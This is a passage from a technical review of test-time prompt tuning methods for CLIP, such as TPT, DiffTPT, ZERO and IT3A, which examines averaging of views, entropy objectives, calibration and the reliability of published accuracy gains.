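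Crops have an advantage here because they are taken from the original pixels. CLIP shrinks the whole image to 224 by 224 pixels, so enlarging one part of it can recover detail lost in the shrinking. Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* that zooming in helps CLIP read the name of an airline or a car brand. Such a crop can contain more information about the class than $E$ does, though never more than $X$. 1S-DAug starts from a noisy copy of the pixels, so its views are also limited by the information in $X$ rather than $E$.

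If the generator receives the classifier's own embedding, then the average prediction over all possible noise is a fixed function of that embedding. In principle, a small network could learn to approximate this function directly, which would save the compute used to generate images.

### Averaging views with related errors

Feng and colleagues argue for variety in words, and the standard formula for averaging correlated quantities makes their case precise. Suppose that CLIP's score for the correct class is off by some error on each view, that this error has variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two views have correlation $r$. The variance of the mean error over $N$ views is then

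$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)=\frac{1}{N^2}\big[Ns^2+N(N-1)\,r s^2\big]=s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

The table gives this variance as a multiple of $s^2$ for two invented values of $r$.

| Views | $r=0.8$ | $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 8 | 0.825 | 0.563 |
| 64 | 0.803 | 0.508 |
| Unlimited | 0.800 | 0.500 |

Averaging eight views whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 gives a lower error variance than averaging any number with a correlation of 0.8. Each error has a part common to all the views, with variance $rs^2$, and a part specific to the view, with variance $(1-r)s^2$, and averaging shrinks only the specific part. For crops, the common part includes anything misleading about the pose, lighting and background. A generator redraws all of these, so its views could plausibly have a lower $r$. Their common part can't vanish, though, because all 63 pictures come from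 the same embedding and its mistakes affect them all.

The comparison assumes that a single generated view is as accurate as a single crop. If generated views had $r=0.5$ and crops had $r=0.8$, the advantage of generated views at 64 views would disappear once a single generated view had 58% higher error variance than a single crop.

The formula also leaves out errors that always go the same way. If the generator's errors average $b$ instead of zero, the mean squared error becomes

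$$b^2+s^2\left(r+\frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

and no number of views reduces $b^2$. A generator that draws every husky as a wolf produces 63 wolves, and their average is a very stable prediction of "wolf". In the example with 64 views, a consistent error of $0.54s$ cancels the whole benefit of lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5.

Confidence selection weakens the argument further. The formula describes a plain average over all views, but TPT and DiffTPT keep only those with the most confident predictions. Those predictions may well agree with each other more than the rest do, which would raise the correlation again.

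### Why minimising entropy rarely changes the answer

Farina and colleagues examined what tuning the prompt does to the averaged prediction itself, and concluded that it seldom changes the top class.

Entropy doesn't depend on which class is ahead, so a certain "cat" satisfies the objective as well as a certain "dog". *Semantic Anchor Transport* (2024) warns of a related problem when a model adapts to a whole batch of images, since giving every image the same arbitrary label also minimises the entropy. With one image, the outcome depends mainly on which class leads at the start. To see why, suppose that the optimiser could freely adjust the class scores $z_c$ behind a single prediction $q$. Gradient descent would then move each score in proportion to

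$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_c}=q_c\,(\log q_c+H)$$

This quantity is always largest for the leading class. For the earlier average of 0.575 dog, 0.24 cat and 0.185 fox, it is 0.24 for dog, −0.11 for cat and −0.13 for fox, so dog's lead grows. In actual prompt tuning, a step can instead favour a rival class, because the same four vectors affect every class score through the text encoder and the average combines several views.

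Farina and colleagues give a condition under which the top class nevertheless stays the same. Let $\hat c$ be the top class of the average before tuning, $\bar p(\hat c)$ its probability, and $\Delta$ the amount by which tuning lowers that probability. They assume that tuning reduces the entropy to zero and that $\bar p(\hat c)>\Delta$. The probability of $\hat c$ after tuning, $\bar p(\hat c)-\Delta$, is therefore above zero. At zero entropy only one class has a probability above zero, so that class must be $\hat c$.

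The proof is correct but covers very little of what happens in practice. A softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly zero, so the inequality always holds, but the entropy can't reach zero as the proof assumes. After one gradient step, it is usually still well above zero. Farina and colleagues also relate $\Delta$ to the gradient through a first-order approximation, which is accurate only for small changes.

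The better evidence is their count of how often the top class of the average stayed the same after one step of tuning on crops. It did so for 95.7% of images on ImageNet, 95.6% on ImageNet-A, 94.9% on ImageNet-V2, 96.8% on ImageNet-R and 91.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. Changes were most common when the average was uncertain before tuning, but even in the most uncertain tenth of ImageNet images, the top class stayed the same for more than 82%. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) takes this result as established and adds an explanation based on the gradient.

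TPT can still improve accuracy because its final answer comes from the original image, and tuning can move that answer towards the one the views' average prediction already gave. Tuning does not always make the two agree. Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* that, under TPT's objective, the augmented views and the original image gave different answers for 20.9% of samples.

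### Voting instead of tuning

If the average already gives the better answer, a classifier can use it directly. ZERO, from Farina and colleagues, does this without a gradient step. Like TPT, it starts from 63 plain crops plus the original, but it keeps the 30% of views with the lowest entropy, about 19 of them. It then sets the softmax temperature to zero, which gives each view's top class a probability of 1 and all other classes 0. Finally, it adds up these predictions and picks the class with the highest total.

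This amounts to a majority vote among the confident views. If there is a tie, the program goes through the remaining views from most to least confident until one breaks the tie. Shu and colleagues had instead tried a majority vote among all the views.

Voting ignores how confident each prediction is, which is sensible only if that confidence is misleading. Suppose a classifier assigns cat a probability of 0.99 on one view, and assigns dog 0.55 and cat 0.40 on each of two others. Averaging favours cat by about 0.60 to 0.37, while voting favours dog. Farina and colleagues chose voting because cropping makes CLIP overconfident. When they replaced the images with crops on which CLIP was confident, the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 1.9 to 13.2 points on ImageNet and from 8.3 to 22.2 points on ImageNet-A, although the crops were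 no harder to classify.

The theory behind the vote comes from ensembles of independent classifiers. With two classes and 19 independent views, the majority is wrong 19% of the time if each view is wrong 40% of the time, and 81% of the time if each view is wrong 60% of the time. Views of one photograph are not independent, as Farina and colleagues acknowledge, so voting helps less in the first case and hurts less in the second.

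They also tested the theory on different photographs of the same class. Pooling CLIP's predictions over all of a class's images gave a lower error than classifying the images one at a time, on ImageNet and on all four natural-shift benchmarks. This is close to the best case for DiffTPT, because separate photographs of a class have the variety that generated views are supposed to supply, and all of them show the correct class.

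With ViT-B/16, ZERO averaged 62.3% on the natural-shift benchmarks, compared with 60.8% for TPT. On the cross-dataset benchmarks, it averaged 64.2%, against 64.8% for TPT. So tuning isn't necessary for the gains under natural shift, but the cross-dataset result is harder to interpret because TPT normally uses AugMix there instead of plain crops. Later work also uses voting. For example, *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) chooses its candidate classes by a vote among low-entropy views.

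ZERO fails when CLIP classifies the views much less accurately than the original images. On EuroSAT's satellite images, CLIP's accuracy was 42.0% on the originals and 35.2% on confident crops, and ZERO's was 34.3%. Across the other nine cross-dataset benchmarks, the rank correlation between the accuracy lost on crops and ZERO's improvement was −0.95. Comparing CLIP's accuracy on generated views and originals should likewise help predict whether pooling the generated views will work. Pooling has a good chance of helping if the two accuracies are close, but will probably do harm if accuracy on the generated views is much lower.

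### Do four steps on mixed views meet the conditions?

DiffTPT takes four steps on a mixture of crops and generated images, and it doesn't satisfy the assumptions behind Farina and colleagues' proposition. Four steps should bring the entropy closer to zero than one step does, but they also make the first-order approximation less accurate. They can move each number in the prompt by up to about 0.02, which isn't obviously small. For a separate visual reasoning task, Shu and colleagues initialised the prompt with random numbers that had a standard deviation of 0.02, so four steps can shift a prompt by an amount comparable to its initial spread. Sukumar and Thayasiyam point out that Adam's first step depends only on the sign of the gradient, so the optimiser takes full-sized steps even when the evidence is weak.

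Generated views also make the top class more likely to change. Varied pictures tend to produce more varied predictions, which flatten the average, and DiffTPT keeps 30% of the views where TPT keeps 10%. Farina and colleagues found that the top class was most likely to change when the average was flat, so their figures of 91% to 97% can't be assumed to hold for DiffTPT. A change of top class can replace a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

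Feng and colleagues report that accuracy on the cross-dataset benchmarks rose from 56.6% with one tuning step to 58.8% with four. The extra tuning may have improved the predictions, or, because DiffTPT takes its final answer from the original image, it may only have brought that answer closer to the one the average over views gave before tuning. A vote over the same mixture of views would distinguish these explanations. If it also reached about 58.8%, the four steps would be using a lot of computation to copy the average's answer to the original image.

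### What the objective does to confidence

Lowering the entropy makes predictions more confident whether or not they are right. Choi and colleagues found that TPT's objective lowered entropy by an average of 0.50 for correct predictions and 0.44 for incorrect ones. On the cross-dataset benchmarks, TPT raised accuracy from 63.4% to 64.6%, but it also raised calibration error from 4.67 to 11.67 points.

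They propose a different objective that compares the original image's prediction $p$ directly with the averaged prediction $p_{\text{aug}}$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{aug}}\,\|\,p)=\sum_{k}p_{\text{aug}}^{(k)}\log\frac{p_{\text{aug}}^{(k)}}{p^{(k)}}$$

This is zero when the two predictions match, so an uncertain average no longer pushes the original towards certainty. Before averaging, they also sharpen the confident views and soften the uncertain ones. On the cross-dataset benchmarks, accuracy rose to 65.7% and the calibration error fell to 3.65 points. The average and the original disagreed on 4.2% of samples, down from 20.9%. Under natural shift, accuracy was 59.6%, slightly below the 60.0% they measured for TPT, but the calibration error was 3.55 points, compared with 11.99 for TPT.

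These results fit the view that tuning helps mainly by moving the original image's prediction toward the average prediction across views. Choi and colleagues didn't use generated views, but DiffTPT keeps TPT's entropy objective and takes more steps, so its confidence scores are probably at least as inflated as TPT's. If accuracy is satisfactory, *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) offers a simpler remedy for the inflated confidence. It compares each prediction's entropy before and after adaptation and, where entropy has fallen, raises the softmax temperature until it returns to its original level. This preserves the order of the classes and therefore the accuracy.

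## Accuracy experiments by the methods' authors

With ResNet-50, DiffTPT was more accurate than TPT on all 15 datasets that Feng and colleagues tested: ImageNet, the four natural-shift benchmarks and the ten cross-dataset benchmarks. All but two of the gains were under 3 points. The largest by far was on EuroSAT, where their TPT baseline scored lower than it did in other experiments. DiffTPT also changes several settings besides the source of the views, so the overall gain doesn't isolate the effect of the generated images.

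### DiffTPT against TPT under natural shift

Feng and colleagues report the following accuracies, in per cent.

| Benchmark | ResNet-50: CLIP | ResNet-50: TPT | ResNet-50: DiffTPT | ViT-B/16: CLIP | ViT-B/16: TPT | ViT-B/16: DiffTPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 53.00 | 55.20 | 55.80 | 59.90 | 64.30 | 65.10 |
| ImageNet-A | 22.81 | 27.34 | 31.06 | 47.14 | 53.67 | 55.68 |
| ImageNet-R | 53.90 | 56.80 | 58.80 | 71.20 | 73.90 | 75.00 |
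| ImageNet-Sketch | 33.50 | 34.50 | 37.10 | 43.00 | 46.40 | 46.80 |
| Average as printed | 40.80 | 43.46 | 45.69 | 55.31 | 59.57 | 60.52 |

DiffTPT raises average accuracy by 2.23 points with ResNet-50 and by 0.95 points with ViT-B/16. ImageNet-A contributes more to these gains than any other benchmark, as it did to TPT's gains over CLIP. On the other three benchmarks, the mean gain is 1.7 points with ResNet-50 and 0.8 points with ViT-B/16.

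The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 5.13% over TPT. This matches the relative improvement with ResNet-50, a gain of 2.23 percentage points over TPT's 43.46%. Anyone who reads the 5.13% as percentage points will think the gain is more than twice as large as it is. The relative improvement with ViT-B/16, the more accurate backbone, is only 1.6%.

Some of the printed averages are also wrong. With ImageNet included, CLIP's average with ResNet-50 is printed as 42.26%, but the five entries average 44.26%. This error adds 2 points to every gain that Feng and colleagues calculate from that figure, so DiffTPT's gain over CLIP on the five datasets is 4.45 points, not 6.45. DiffTPT's printed ViT-B/16 average of 60.52% is too low. The four entries in the table above average about 60.65%, which would make its gain over TPT 1.08 points.

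### How much could be sampling error

For these results, Feng and colleagues drew about 1,000 images per dataset at random from all the classes instead of using the complete test sets. The example command in the *DiffTPT* code fits this, since it saves the generated images in a folder labelled "imagenet-r_1k", although ImageNet-R has 30,000 images. Some samples seem to have been slightly larger. CLIP's 62.45% on flowers, for instance, corresponds to 637 correct answers out of 1,020, which would be ten images from each of the 102 classes.

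An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen images has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy near 50% measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.1 points. CLIP's accuracy also varied with the choice of images. With ViT-B/16 and the fixed prompt, it scored 67.3% on the ImageNet sample for DiffTPT and 63.6% on the sample that the same group later used for IT3A. Shu and colleagues measured 66.73% on the complete validation set.

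Averaging over four benchmarks reduces the standard error to about 0.76 points. If TPT and DiffTPT had classified separate samples, the difference between their averages would have a standard error of about 1.1 points. The gain with ResNet-50 would then be about two standard errors, and the gain with ViT-B/16 about one.

However, this calculation probably overstates the uncertainty, because Feng and colleagues appear to have given every method the same images. A sample that happens to be hard lowers both accuracies, and much of that effect cancels out in the difference. A paired test takes this into account by looking only at images that exactly one of the two methods classifies correctly. Let $b$ be the number that only DiffTPT gets right and $c$ the number that only TPT gets right. The estimated gain and its approximate standard error are

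$$\hat d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat d)\approx\frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

On ImageNet-R with ResNet-50, DiffTPT gained 2 points, or about 20 more correct images per 1,000. If it corrected 30 images and introduced errors on 10 others, the standard error would be 0.63 points and the improvement would be clear. With 110 corrections and 90 new errors, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the improvement could easily be due to chance.

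Feng and colleagues report the accuracies but not $b$ and $c$. If exactly one of the two methods was right on 10% of the images in each benchmark, the average gain over the four benchmarks would have a standard error of 0.5 points. The gain would then be more than four standard errors with ResNet-50 and about two with ViT-B/16. They also don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the effect of generating a different set of images is unknown.

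With ResNet-50, DiffTPT beat TPT on all 15 datasets, which is more convincing than any single gain. If the two methods were equally good and each dataset were a coin toss, the probability of this would be 1 in 32,768. Sampling error could account for many of the individual gains, but it is unlikely to explain the overall improvement. That improvement could still come from something other than the generated views, such as the extra tuning steps or a poorly set up TPT baseline.

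### The complete test sets and EuroSAT

In a supplement, Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison on the full test sets of nine datasets. These are the results with ResNet-50, in per cent.

| Benchmark | CLIP | TPT | DiffTPT | Gain over TPT, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 23.69 | 22.56 | 41.70 | 19.14 |
| Caltech101 (general objects) | 85.88 | 87.22 | 89.70 | 2.48 |
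| UCF101 (human actions) | 58.84 | 60.77 | 63.20 | 2.43 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 51.41 | 55.07 | 55.87 | 0.80 |
| Cars | 55.70 | 58.56 | 59.33 | 0.77 |
| Pets | 83.57 | 84.44 | 85.12 | 0.68 |
| Flowers | 61.75 | 62.57 | 63.22 | 0.65 |
| Aircraft | 15.66 | 17.60 | 18.25 | 0.65 |
| Textures | 40.37 | 40.96 | 41.31 | 0.35 |
| Average | 52.98 | 54.42 | 57.52 | 3.10 |

EuroSAT alone accounts for 68% of DiffTPT's average gain over TPT. On the other eight datasets, the gain averages 1.1 points. With ViT-B/16, DiffTPT raises the average across all nine datasets from 62.21% to 63.27%. EuroSAT, where accuracy rises from 38.26% to 45.20%, accounts for 73% of that increase, and the mean gain on the other eight is about 0.3 points.

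Results were similar on the smaller samples, where DiffTPT raised the average cross-dataset accuracy with ResNet-50 from 56.98% to 59.85%. Two thirds of that increase came from EuroSAT.

#### A weak baseline on EuroSAT

Feng and colleagues report unusually low accuracy for TPT on EuroSAT. With ResNet-50, they got 22.56%, which is below unmodified CLIP, whereas Shu and colleagues originally reported 28.33%. Sheng and colleagues later re-ran TPT in their own benchmark and got 28.41%. With ViT-B/16, Feng and colleagues got 38.26%, compared with 42.44% in the original paper.

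Feng and colleagues' ResNet-50 results for TPT differ greatly from those that Shu and colleagues published only on EuroSAT, the dataset that contributes most of DiffTPT's advantage. On each of the remaining eight datasets, the results are within 0.4 points of each other. The reason for the EuroSAT difference is unclear. Using plain crops instead of AugMix could have lowered Feng and colleagues' EuroSAT result, since CLIP does badly on crops of satellite images, but that change should have affected other datasets too.

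Replacing the EuroSAT baseline with the original figure changes the comparison as follows. All values are in points.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT gain, as reported | 19.1 | 6.9 |
| EuroSAT gain, with the original TPT figure | 13.4 | 2.8 |
| Average gain on nine datasets, as reported | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Average gain on nine datasets, with the original TPT figure | 2.5 | 0.6 |

DiffTPT has a large advantage on EuroSAT with ResNet-50. This may come from the image generator's encoder, if that is the larger ViT-L/14, since a stronger model can help ResNet-50 more than ViT-B/16. DiffTPT improves on CLIP's EuroSAT accuracy by 18 points with ResNet-50 and only 3 with ViT-B/16, which fits this explanation. But the gap could also arise because ResNet-50 starts at 24% and has more room to improve than ViT-B/16, which starts at 42%. With ViT-B/16, CLIP with 80 text templates beats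 DiffTPT on EuroSAT by 5 points without any generated images.

#### Natural shift on the complete sets

On ImageNet-V2, the only natural-shift benchmark in the supplement, DiffTPT is 0.8 points more accurate than TPT with ResNet-50 but 0.6 points less accurate with ViT-B/16 (63.72% compared with 64.30%). Feng and colleagues describe the results on the complete test sets as "completely consistent" with those from the smaller samples, but in the smaller samples DiffTPT was ahead on ImageNet-V2 with both backbones.

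TPT's figure of 64.30% may be a mistake. It is identical to the result on the 1,000-image sample, and Shu and colleagues reported 63.45%, which would put DiffTPT 0.3 points ahead. Either way, the difference between DiffTPT and TPT with the stronger backbone is small on ImageNet-V2, the one natural-shift benchmark that Feng and colleagues tested in full. ImageNet-V2 is a mild shift, so the benefits could be larger on cartoons or sketches, but the only evidence for that comes from the samples of about 1,000 images.

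### Starting from a learned prompt

TPT also does worse than expected outside EuroSAT. Both sets of authors ran experiments that started from the prompts CoOp and CoCoOp had learned from labelled ImageNet images. This variant isn't zero-shot, but it offers another check on the baseline. The table gives the average gain under natural shift, in points, over the same starting prompt without test-time tuning.

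| Starting prompt and backbone | TPT, Shu and colleagues | TPT, Feng and colleagues | DiffTPT, Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a", ResNet-50 | 3.20 | 2.66 | 4.89 |
| "a photo of a", ViT-B/16 | 3.61 | 4.26 | 5.21 |
| CoOp, ResNet-50 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 4.34 |
| CoOp, ViT-B/16 | 3.55 | 3.16 | 3.46 |
| CoCoOp, ResNet-50 | 2.01 | 0.65 | 3.13 |
| CoCoOp, ViT-B/16 | 2.70 | −0.02 | 1.23 |

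Shu and colleagues used the complete test sets, so the images differ and small discrepancies between the two TPT columns are expected. The columns agree reasonably well with both the ordinary starting prompt and CoOp. This agreement supports the main comparison under natural shift, where TPT seems to have worked about as well as Shu and colleagues found.

With CoCoOp, however, TPT loses most or all of its benefit in Feng and colleagues' experiments. On ordinary ImageNet with ViT-B/16, TPT lowered CoCoOp's accuracy from 71.4% to 67.3%, whereas Shu and colleagues saw almost no change. DiffTPT recovered only part of that loss, reaching 69.3%. CoCoOp computes a separate prompt for each image, so it is harder to combine with test-time tuning than a fixed prompt is, and the two groups may have combined them differently. DiffTPT's lead over TPT with CoCoOp is therefore weak evidence about generated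 views. With ViT-B/16, DiffTPT's gains over both learned prompts are smaller than those Shu and colleagues obtained with crops alone.

### What changed besides the source of the views

The main comparison keeps each method's default settings. Moving from TPT to DiffTPT changes all of the following.

| Setting | TPT | DiffTPT |
|---|---|---|
| Views per test image, including the original | 64 | 128 |
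| Generated views | 0 | 63 |
| Share kept by confidence selection | 10% | 30% |
| Views in the average | about 6 | about 34 on the likeliest readings |
| Similarity filter | None | Keeps 80% of generated views |
| Tuning steps | 1 | 4 |

A direct test of the generated images would replace them with 63 additional crops and keep everything else the same. Without that comparison, the best evidence is Shu and colleagues' tests of TPT's settings with ResNet-50. Extra crops or steps added little accuracy, and keeping 10% of the views worked better than keeping more. None of these changes alone improved accuracy by nearly as much as the 2.23 points that DiffTPT gained with the same backbone, so the generated views probably helped. The evidence for this is weaker with ViT-B/16, where DiffTPT gained 1.08 points.

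This argument holds only if the changes don't interact. Four steps might fit the prompt too closely to one photograph when there are six similar crops, but be useful when there are 34 varied views. In that case, part of the gain would depend on averaging more views, whether or not a diffusion model made them. Adding crops also wouldn't show whether the benefit comes from a stronger encoder, which would take a second control in which the generator receives the classifier's own embedding.

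### Varying the steps, the number of views and the mix

Feng and colleagues also varied some of DiffTPT's settings. Most of these ablations just show how the settings affect DiffTPT, but two help explain its advantage.

#### Tuning steps

More than five tuning steps slightly lowered DiffTPT's accuracy on the cross-dataset benchmarks. With one step, its accuracy was 56.6%, below the 56.98% that TPT reached with one step in the main results. Yet Feng and colleagues state that DiffTPT always outperforms TPT in this test.

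The figures may not be directly comparable. With four steps, DiffTPT scored 59.85% in the main results but 58.8% in the steps experiment, even though both used the default settings. The images or some other detail must have differed. If the one-step result was also about a point too low, DiffTPT would lead TPT by roughly 0.7 points at one step. The published figures are therefore consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to a small lead at one step. Either way, the extra three steps account for about 2.2 of the 2.87 points by which DiffTPT beat TPT on these benchmarks.

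TPT got no benefit from additional steps, so the varied generated views may still be why four steps help. Feng and colleagues didn't report the accuracy of averaging predictions over the views without tuning, which would show how much the tuning adds.

#### Number of views

DiffTPT's accuracy levelled off at around 64 views, the same number as TPT's, and was no worse with 128. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the similarity filter protects the prompt from bad images, but accuracy could also plateau if bad images made up a constant share of the views.

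The DiffTPT paper reports that eight views improve on CLIP by "more than 3.5% and 4.6%" under natural shift and on the cross-dataset benchmarks, without specifying whether these are points or relative improvements. If they are points, eight views give nearly all of the 4.7-point cross-dataset gain and more than two thirds of the 4.9-point natural-shift gain. In the later IT3A experiments, DiffTPT with seven generated views and seven crops gained 3.35 points under natural shift and 2.28 on the cross-dataset benchmarks, so at least the cross-dataset figure may be relative. A small number of generated images seems to provide much of the benefit under natural shift.

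The levelling off fits the formula for averaging correlated errors and suggests that doubling the number of views added little to DiffTPT's lead over TPT.

#### Crops and generated images together

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues varied the numbers of crop views and generated views independently, using ResNet-50. Under natural shift, adding either kind improved accuracy, and generated views helped more. On the cross-dataset benchmarks, adding crops to a fixed number of generated views improved accuracy markedly. This supports using both kinds, but adding views of one kind also increased the total, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the mix.

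In the supplement, accuracy under natural shift rose at first as the ratio of generated views increased, but started to fall when it reached 0.4. The cross-dataset results also rose and then fell. If the ratio means the share of all views, the default of 63 generated images in 128 is already past the best point. The main text's conclusion that more synthetic data improves performance under natural shift seems to hold only when the generated images don't replace crops.

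The evidence may also come from fewer datasets than it appears to. *Diffusion-Enhanced Test-time Adaptation with Text and Image Augmentation* presents the same experiment again and identifies the two settings as ImageNet-R and UCF101, one dataset for each kind of shift. Feng and colleagues had described the results as averages, though they also said that most datasets support the conclusions.

#### Tuning the settings on the test benchmarks

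Feng and colleagues chose four steps and the filter thresholds after measuring accuracy on the same benchmarks used in the main comparison. This favours DiffTPT, because some settings will do well on a particular sample by chance. TPT's settings came from ImageNet's validation images and from the validation splits of the cross-dataset benchmarks. The bias is probably modest because there were only a few settings to choose, but many of DiffTPT's gains are also modest.

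### IT3A on a small budget

Feng's group compared IT3A, which used seven generated images and seven text templates, with a reduced version of DiffTPT, which used seven generated images instead of its usual 63 and seven crops instead of 64. They again used 1,000 images for each dataset, but not the same ones as before. The average accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

| Benchmarks and backbone | CLIP | TPT | DiffTPT | IT3A |
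|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shift, ResNet-50 | 40.53 | 40.50 | 43.88 | 46.75 |
| Natural shift, ViT-B/16 | 56.30 | 56.38 | 59.10 | 59.25 |
| Cross-dataset, ResNet-50 | 55.54 | 55.69 | 57.82 | 58.88 |
| Cross-dataset, ViT-B/16 | 63.35 | 63.28 | 63.68 | 65.13 |

Under natural shift with ResNet-50, TPT gained nothing over CLIP, while DiffTPT gained 3.35 points and IT3A gained 6.22. With ViT-B/16, IT3A led DiffTPT by only 0.15 points, or six images out of 4,000. It was 3.2 points worse than DiffTPT on ImageNet-A, which offset its gains on the other three benchmarks.

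IT3A's abstract gives a 5.50% increase over earlier test-time prompt tuning methods. This figure is the gain over CLIP in percentage points with ResNet-50, averaged over ImageNet and the four natural-shift benchmarks. It equals the gain over TPT only because TPT and CLIP had the same average. IT3A gained 2.56 points over DiffTPT, another earlier test-time prompt tuning method. The paper's conclusion gives a different figure for the improvement over TPT, 4.98%.

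#### Why TPT did nothing

On ImageNet and the natural-shift benchmarks, TPT's accuracy differed from CLIP's by at most 0.2 percentage points. This is surprising because Shu and colleagues measured a gain of more than 2 points with eight views.

TPT's selection rule may be responsible. It keeps the most confident 10% of the views, or 0.8 of a view when there are eight. Rounding down would leave no views to tune on, and rounding up would leave only one. Tuning on one view could make CLIP more confident about it but couldn't make its predictions agree across views. DiffTPT keeps 30%, or about four of its 15 images. A fairer baseline would let TPT keep two or three of its eight views.

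Rounding can't fully explain this, though. On the cross-dataset benchmarks with ViT-B/16, the same small-budget TPT raised accuracy on human actions by 4.1 points and lowered it on EuroSAT by 3.6, so the tuning clearly had an effect. DiffTPT also gained only 0.03 points under natural shift when it started from CoCoOp's prompt with ResNet-50, compared with 3.13 in the earlier paper. Using fewer views might reduce the gain, but losing nearly all of it suggests that the prompt hardly changed in some of these runs. The result for TPT under natural shift is therefore poor evidence that crops are useless on a small budget.

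#### Whether the budgets were equal

IT3A and DiffTPT generated the same number of images, so the comparison is fair on the most computationally intensive step. It is less fair overall because IT3A had more data to learn from. Counting the originals, IT3A used 64 pairs of image and text template, while DiffTPT used 15 images and one template. TPT used the least data, with eight images and one template.

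Much of IT3A's 2.87-point lead over DiffTPT with ResNet-50 could come from its additional templates. In Shu and colleagues' experiments, averaging 80 templates improved CLIP by 2.4 points under natural shift without any tuning or generated images. Eight templates from GPT-4 may help more or less than 80 hand-written ones, and the gains need not be additive. Feng's group didn't test CLIP with the eight templates, although the DiffTPT paper had included CLIP with 80.

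The adapter and the filter on class scores are also differences, so the comparison supports the full combination of changes with ResNet-50, but not any individual change. Testing one change at a time would show which ones matter.

#### Results by subject

With ResNet-50, EuroSAT again accounts for most of the cross-dataset improvement over CLIP (65% for DiffTPT and 61% for IT3A). With ViT-B/16, IT3A lost 0.9 points on EuroSAT but gained an average of 2.1 on the other nine datasets. This is the best evidence for IT3A in these experiments, because the improvement comes from many subjects and ViT-B/16 is the stronger backbone.

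DiffTPT was less accurate than CLIP on some subjects that require fine distinctions, by 4.5 points on flowers with ResNet-50 and by 3.5 points on aircraft with ViT-B/16. Generated pictures of the wrong species or aircraft variant could cause such losses. Small-budget prompt tuning itself may instead be the cause, since TPT, which uses only crops, also lost 2.4 points on flowers and 2.8 on aircraft. IT3A lost 2.2 points on flowers and gained 1.4 on aircraft.

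#### The adapter and the number of steps

Starting IT3A's adapter from weights learned on labelled ImageNet images, instead of random weights, barely raised the natural-shift average with ResNet-50, from 46.75% to 46.83%. With ViT-B/16, the average rose from 59.25% to 61.05%, mostly because accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 51.3% to 56.1%. Random starting weights may therefore be partly why IT3A fell behind DiffTPT on that benchmark.

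Feng's group varied the number of steps, the size of the adapter and the amount of augmentation on ImageNet-A and the texture dataset DTD. More images and more templates both improved accuracy on ImageNet-A, but more templates made little difference on DTD. The number of adapter layers affected accuracy only slightly. Adapters with one to eight layers scored between 32.0% and 33.9% on ImageNet-A, and their scores on DTD differed by at most 0.7 points.

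More tuning steps made a larger difference, although the description of this experiment seems to swap the two datasets. Accuracy reportedly rose from 27.3% to 33.8% on textures and levelled off at 42.5% on ImageNet-A, but in the main results with ResNet-50, IT3A scored 42.3% on textures and 33.9% on ImageNet-A. If the datasets are swapped, the extra steps added 6.5 points on ImageNet-A, a large part of IT3A's 10.1-point gain over CLIP there. As with DiffTPT, Feng's group chose the number of steps using benchmarks that also count towards the main results.

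## Independent benchmarks and audits of view-based adaptation

Nearly all accuracy figures for DiffTPT and IT3A come from the group that developed them. Two other groups have re-run DiffTPT, and neither found a clear advantage over TPT. In 2025, Sheng and colleagues released TTA-VLM, a benchmark that runs 15 adaptation methods under one protocol, but it excludes every method that needs a generative model. Sukumar and Thayasiyam audited the selection and tuning steps that DiffTPT shares with TPT, but used only crops.

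### Fifteen methods under one protocol

The TTA-VLM benchmark contains eight methods that treat each image separately, as TPT does, and seven that also draw on earlier test images. Sheng and colleagues ran them on ImageNet, the natural-shift benchmarks and the cross-dataset benchmarks. Each single-image method used 64 views, 63 of them made with AugMix, and the template "a photo of a [class]". Other settings followed each method's original code. To keep the comparison fair, Sheng and colleagues excluded methods that rely on image generators, language models or ImageNet statistics, but they plan to add these methods later.

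The table gives their results with ResNet-50, in per cent. Calibration error is the average over ImageNet and the four natural-shift benchmarks.

| Method | What it does | Cross-dataset accuracy | Natural-shift accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Uses the original image only | 55.84 | 40.70 | 6.07 |
| TPT | Tunes the prompt on confident views | 57.80 | 43.83 | 16.44 |
| C-TPT | Adds a term to TPT that controls the spread of the class embeddings | 57.37 | 42.71 | 12.01 |
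| RLCF | Tunes with a CLIP model as the source of reward | 57.07 | 44.17 | 28.81 |
| TPS | Shifts the class embeddings instead of the prompt | 56.86 | 43.80 | 36.50 |
| MTA | Weights the views without tuning | 56.82 | 43.89 | 20.95 |
| R-TPT | Lowers each view's entropy separately | 56.37 | 43.58 | 15.58 |
| ZERO | Takes a vote among confident views | 55.76 | 44.24 | Not measured |

None of the later methods tested in TTA-VLM beat TPT on the cross-dataset benchmarks, and the best of them led it by only 0.4 points under natural shift. Feng and colleagues reported a 2.2-point lead for DiffTPT with the same backbone. If that figure held up under a common protocol, DiffTPT would be a clear exception among TPT's successors, so its absence from TTA-VLM is a major omission.

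Methods that use earlier test images did better, reaching 59.4% on the cross-dataset benchmarks and 44.9% under natural shift. However, they need a stream of related images, while DiffTPT needs only one image.

#### A different model

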